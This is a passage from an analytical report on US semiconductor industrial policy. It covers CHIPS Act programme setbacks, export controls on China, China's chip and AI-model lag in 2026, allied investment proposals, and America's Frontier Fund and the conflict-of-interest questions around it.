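Most of the cancelled money, $7.4 billion, was for the National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and universities were to share equipment and test new designs before a manufacturer committed to them. A non-profit called Natcast ran the centre and had signed up 200 members. In August 2025 Commerce told Natcast that the government had set it up illegally and that its contract was void, and Natcast dismissed its whole staff the next month. Commerce issued a new charter in April 2026 and plans to run the centre itself. A month later, its officials still hadn't approached the defence and energy departments, which are both supposed to take part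 under the law. According to GAO, two years or more of planning were lost, along with $64.1 million in closing costs.

The packaging programme has also stalled. The Commerce Department awarded three projects $100 million each in January 2025, then ended one and left the other two waiting. That prolongs the Arizona fab's dependence on packaging in Taiwan.

Start-ups have lost out too. The law required the technology centre to set up an investment fund for them with private partners, which was the closest Congress came to addressing Louie's first market failure. Commerce has since allowed itself to invest directly in companies, and has made or promised awards for lithography, materials and quantum computing. GAO could not determine how these awards fit the programmes Congress had ordered, and Commerce had no date for bringing in private partners.

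### Should policy favour factories at all?

A 2022 paper from Brookings, a Washington think tank, raised the main objection to this approach three months after the law passed. It argued that the government should strengthen the entire chip industry rather than aim only for more fabs, because America's advantages lie in research, finance and new companies, and matching other countries' subsidies means competing where America is weak. The paper added that research breakthroughs would do as much as subsidies to decide where future fabs are built.

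Brookings proposed using the CHIPS money as the core of a government equity fund, which could grow to more than $300 billion with private co-investment and would reinvest its profits in the industry. The proposal also included more immigrant engineers, faster permits, more risk capital for start-ups, and a professional team largely shielded from short-term politics. The government later followed part of this plan by buying shares in companies, but officials negotiated each deal separately.

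Louie already concedes much of the objection. He began his list of market failures with start-ups rather than fabs, and he asked for skilled workers and easier permits. He also ran an investment fund. In 2023 he complained about the rush to build the newest fabs. But his own choice for spending a large sum was a single fab.

The Brookings proposal still differs from Louie's view of what a fab is for. Its fund would back projects that earn market returns. An American fab that costs more than a Taiwanese one may never earn them, because customers won't pay extra in peacetime for protection against a war. If that protection is worth having, the government has to pay for some of it without expecting the money back. This is the strongest part of Louie's case for subsidies, but it justifies only as much capacity as the country would need in an emergency, and he never said how much that was.

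## Staying ahead of China through export controls, allies and private investment

The NSCAI's plan for chips combined subsidies with efforts to hold China back. The commissioners wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in designing and making the most advanced chips. "It could not be clearer, in our view," Schmidt said of this target in March 2021, according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript. Louie endorsed the target along with the other commissioners, but he doesn't seem to have repeated it in his own statements.

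### What a two-generation lead is worth

In the commission's 2021 assessment, TSMC and Samsung were making 5 nm chips, while the best Chinese process was 12 nm. The generations in between were 10 nm and 7 nm, but some companies skipped 10 nm, so China was two or three generations behind, depending on whether 10 nm is counted.

The aim was to keep an existing lead, but in fabrication that lead depended on foreign companies. Intel was still at 10 nm, and the United States was two generations ahead only if TSMC's and Samsung's fabs counted as its own. This is why Robert Work feared that losing Taiwan would put the United States behind.

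The commissioners also warned that a fixed lead would matter less over time, because the gains from each new generation are shrinking. Suppose each generation does 40 percent more work for the same electricity. A two-generation lead then nearly doubles the work (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96). If the gain falls to 15 percent, the same lead adds only about a third (1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32). A rival could make up that difference by running a third more chips and paying for the power, if it could get enough chips. So the number of chips each side can make matters as much as the number of generations between them.

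### How subsidies were meant to support export controls

NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) proposed export controls mainly on chipmaking equipment. The commissioners thought controls on AI algorithms would fail because the algorithms were already widely available, and that sweeping controls on general-use chips would badly damage American chip companies.

They wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse nearly all licences to sell China extreme ultraviolet lithography machines or the older argon fluoride immersion machines. Immersion machines project light through a film of water, and the best can make chips below 16 nm. Refusing licences would also make it harder for Chinese fabs to repair equipment they already had.

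This would cost the toolmakers a lot of business, since China accounted for 29 percent of world imports of chipmaking equipment from 2014 to 2018. The subsidies were supposed to help, because new American fabs would also need Dutch and Japanese machines, and those orders could replace some of the lost Chinese sales. The commissioners thought this especially important for allied governments that were reluctant to hurt their own companies.

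The link is sensible, but events moved too fast to test it. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls on 7 October 2022, two months after the CHIPS Act became law. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that Washington then needed its allies because China would probably have taken decades to replace the American machines alone, but might have needed only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed in January 2023 to restrict sales, before most of the subsidised fabs could have ordered much equipment. American pressure probably influenced them more than the prospect of new customers.

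The 2022 controls also went well beyond the commissioners' proposals for AI chips by restricting sales of high-end chips to China. The commissioners had wanted American companies to report those sales and certify that buyers wouldn't use the chips for mass surveillance. Nvidia responded to the controls by selling China slightly slower chips, which the Commerce Department found gave "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The government therefore widened the controls in October 2023, and it made more major changes in December 2024 and January 2025 (CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*).

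### What Louie has said about controls

Louie has said much less on the subject than the commission wrote. At the 2021 hearing he asked Congress to modernise export controls, but he spent more time on foreign investors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for security risks, and Louie complained that its rules were still "fundamentally" voluntary. He wanted companies in critical fields to disclose any money from China or Russia. He said technology companies had waited years for an official list of those fields and were guessing which deals to report. He expected most of these investments to be harmless.

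In his 2022 Senate testimony, Louie supported restricting the transfer of "truly sensitive technologies" to competitors, and he thought closer investment ties with allies would build support for these restrictions. In November 2023 he defended controls that covered only a handful of technologies. These statements fit a narrow policy that allies help to enforce. He doesn't seem to have discussed the rules issued since then, so his earlier statements don't show whether he supports them.

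### How far behind China's chips are in 2026

China's largest foundry is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). Its most advanced known process, N+3, is still in the 7 nm class, according to a report on a teardown of a phone processor from the Chinese electronics company Huawei (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). SMIC now fits more transistors into the same area, but the processor is significantly less efficient than its foreign rivals.

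TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in late 2025, three generations after 7 nm. By that count, the United States and its partners have met the commission's target. The gap is smaller for AI because data-centre chips mostly use 3, 4 and 5 nm processes, which puts SMIC one or two generations behind.

China's bigger problem is probably making enough chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited output as a more immediate constraint than Chinese design skills. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several exposures, which takes longer and spoils more chips. The Dutch government began restricting advanced immersion machines only in 2023, more than two years after the commission proposed it, and Chinese fabs used the time to stock up on them.

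It is less clear how much of the lag the controls have caused. ITIF (2024) quotes Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights as saying that Chinese companies had been two generations behind both ten and five years earlier, and still were. The 2022 controls can't have caused all of a gap that existed long before them, but they may have stopped China from closing it.

Huawei is pressing ahead with new AI processors without waiting for better fabs. Its Ascend 960 series is due on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The state-run Global Times reported that one version should be ready in the first quarter, three quarters earlier than planned, and that Huawei promises yearly upgrades through 2029 (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). However, designing chips faster does not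 increase Huawei's fab capacity.

### The three-month gap in AI models

The best evidence against the controls comes from Chinese AI models. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. Kimi comes from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, and anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A new generation of chips usually takes two years or more, so three months seems a small lead in models to get from a two-generation lead in chips.

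The comparison leaves out the stronger models that leading American laboratories have not released. More importantly, Chinese laboratories haven't had to rely on Chinese chips, because they could use Nvidia processors in data centres outside China without importing them. The small gap therefore reflects this loophole more than the quality of SMIC's chips.

The US government has now moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. Since 19 November 2026, these chips have needed a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation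 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). If Moonshot is right, a shortage of computing power does hold Chinese developers back, and the earlier controls did too little because they still allowed remote access. The rule is only weeks old, so its effect on Chinese models won't be visible for some time.

### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Reinsch (2024) argues in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that export controls push Chinese companies to develop their own chipmaking equipment and to buy more from third countries. In this view, American toolmakers lose sales, and the United States eventually loses some of its technological lead.

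The main reply is that China was going to try to do without foreign equipment anyway. The first of ten conclusions in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* is that China had this ambition long before America widened its use of controls.

That answer works well for the Chinese government but less well for Chinese companies. A fab manager who could buy the best American machine had little reason to risk a production line on an untested Chinese one, whatever Beijing wanted. The controls cut off the American machines, and Chinese toolmakers gained customers whose orders help them improve.

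SMIC's latest results show both effects. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8 percent of it from China, and industry observers told Global Times that the move to domestic chips was now irreversible whatever Washington did (Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). But the AI-related chips that SMIC credited for the strong quarter included power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which are useful in AI servers but don't need leading-edge logic.

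The controls probably slow China now but help its toolmakers later, as the commissioners more or less expected. Their draft executive order described controls as a way to slow competitors, "not stop them in their tracks", and required officials to estimate how long a rival would need to develop its own alternative. It also stated that controls couldn't replace investment at home. A delay is worth much less if the country doesn't use the time, and by that standard the weakest part of American policy in 2026 is the chip research programme, which had spent only about 5 percent of its money.

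### Why Louie wants allies and not self-sufficiency

Louie doesn't want the United States to make everything itself. He told the senators, "We cannot become resilient on our own," and put the cost of reshoring the whole chip supply chain at $1 trillion, about 25 times what the CHIPS Act provided for manufacturing.

He footnoted most of his figures but gave no source for this one. It probably comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which put the cost at $1 trillion or more. But that estimate was for every major region of the world becoming self-sufficient, so the cost for the United States alone would be smaller. His point still holds, because even a few hundred billion dollars would be a lot to spend on copying what the Netherlands and Japan already do well.

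Instead he proposed near-shoring, which moves production to nearby countries, and friend-shoring, which moves it to allies. He expected three groups to play a key role: the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) and AUKUS (Australia, Britain and the United States). These groups include the countries that make the best lithography machines, and they could coordinate export controls and investment in new suppliers. But Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the best chips, don't belong to any of them.

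Friend-shoring also doesn't remove the danger by itself, because the chips are already made in a friendly country, Taiwan. It helps only if some production moves to allies that a war in East Asia wouldn't reach.

Louie wanted to draw on allies' investment as well as their factories. His plan would give allied investors quicker approval for joint ventures and other deals. He compared it to TSA Pre-Check, which lets travellers who have passed a background check go through airport security faster. The commissioners had said in 2021 that CFIUS treated an investor it had approved 100 times like one it had never seen before. They proposed a waiver for investors with a good record, as well as clear standards for exempting more allied countries. At the time only Australia, Canada and Britain qualified for exemption. The Treasury announced plans for a fast track for allied investors in May 2025.

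### ESGD and the risk of investing in autocracies

Louie also wanted to make investing in China less attractive. He proposed adding a D for democracy to the environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria that many investors already used to judge companies. Companies would disclose their exposure to authoritarian countries and report to their risk committees on how well their supply chains could withstand a shock. Investors would then demand higher returns for the extra risk, so raising money would become more expensive for factories in autocracies and cheaper for those in democracies.

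Louie's proposal to score companies on democracy was timely in May 2022, when Western companies were writing off their assets in Russia. But democracy is a poor measure of the risk that worries him most. A company that depended entirely on TSMC's fabs in Taiwan could get an excellent score because Taiwan is a democracy, despite the danger from China. His proposal for reporting on resilience would address that risk much better.

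No American regulator seems to have adopted ESGD, and ESG itself has lost much of its political support in Washington. But since January 2025, Treasury rules have gone beyond disclosure, forbidding some American investments in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies as well as requiring investors to report others.

### America's Frontier Fund

In 2022 Louie told Fox Business that the country needed to draw Wall Street's capital away from "places like Shanghai". AFF was his attempt to do that and to ease the shortage of capital for hardware start-ups.

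Schmidt and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel backed the fund, and its board included former Defense Secretary Ash Carter and former National Security Adviser H.R. McMaster. AFF didn't disclose how much it had raised. It stressed that it had taken no government money and that donors had no say in its investments. But The New York Times reported in 2022 that AFF had asked lawmakers for $1 billion, according to The Intercept's *White House-Linked Venture Capital Fund Boasts China War Would Be Great*.

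AFF looks smaller today than that request implied. An undated directory entry, *America's Frontier Fund*, gives its first fund a target of $315 million, with $140 million from private investors and $175 million in government loans. If those figures are right, government loans would supply more than half the money, although AFF once stressed its independence from public funding. New Mexico seems to have invested too. Private Equity International's *America's Frontier Fund overview* links AFF to a story about $430 million that the New Mexico State Investment Council committed to several funds.

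The same profile, also undated, shows AFF raising money for two funds. Altss' *America's Frontier Fund* lists Louie on a team that invests in microelectronics and other fields. AFF is therefore probably still active in December 2026. The target for its first fund is slightly more than 1 percent of the $25 billion that Louie wanted for a fab.

### The "10x" remark and the conflict of interest

In February 2023 The Intercept reported on a recording from a technology finance event held on 1 February at Silicon Valley Bank's offices in Manhattan. A man who called himself "Tom" attended in place of Blashek, AFF's president. After the panel discussion he talked to other guests about AFF's investments in "choke points", such as computer chips and rare earth minerals. "If the China-Taiwan situation happens, some of our investments will 10x, like overnight," he said. Jack Poulson, who runs the watchdog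 group Tech Inquiry and attended the event, published the audio.

Tom described an unnamed component with a total market of $200 million that was critical to a $50 billion market. If only China produced it, he said, a "kinetic event in the Pacific", meaning a war, would multiply its value by ten. Louie didn't make the remark, and the article doesn't quote him. The headline's claim that the fund "boasts" about war is somewhat overstated, since the remark came from a conversation after a panel.

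The conflict of interest is still a serious charge. Louie ran AFF, a fund that could profit from a crisis over Taiwan, while he sat on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board and the State Department's Foreign Affairs Policy Board. AFF also led the Quad Investor Network, a White House-sponsored group of investors. The Intercept didn't show that Louie had slanted any advice to help the fund, but he could have a conflict of interest without doing so. AFF did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment, so it is unclear from the article whether he stayed out of discussions that affected AFF's investments. He has very likely left the intelligence board since then.

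The investments themselves have a reasonable defence. A second supplier of a scarce component may struggle in peacetime and become extremely valuable in a war, so private investors tend not to fund one. If AFF funds it early, a war does less damage and China has less leverage. But this defence works only if AFF's money creates new capacity. Buying a stake in an existing supplier could bring the same tenfold gain without making the component any less scarce.
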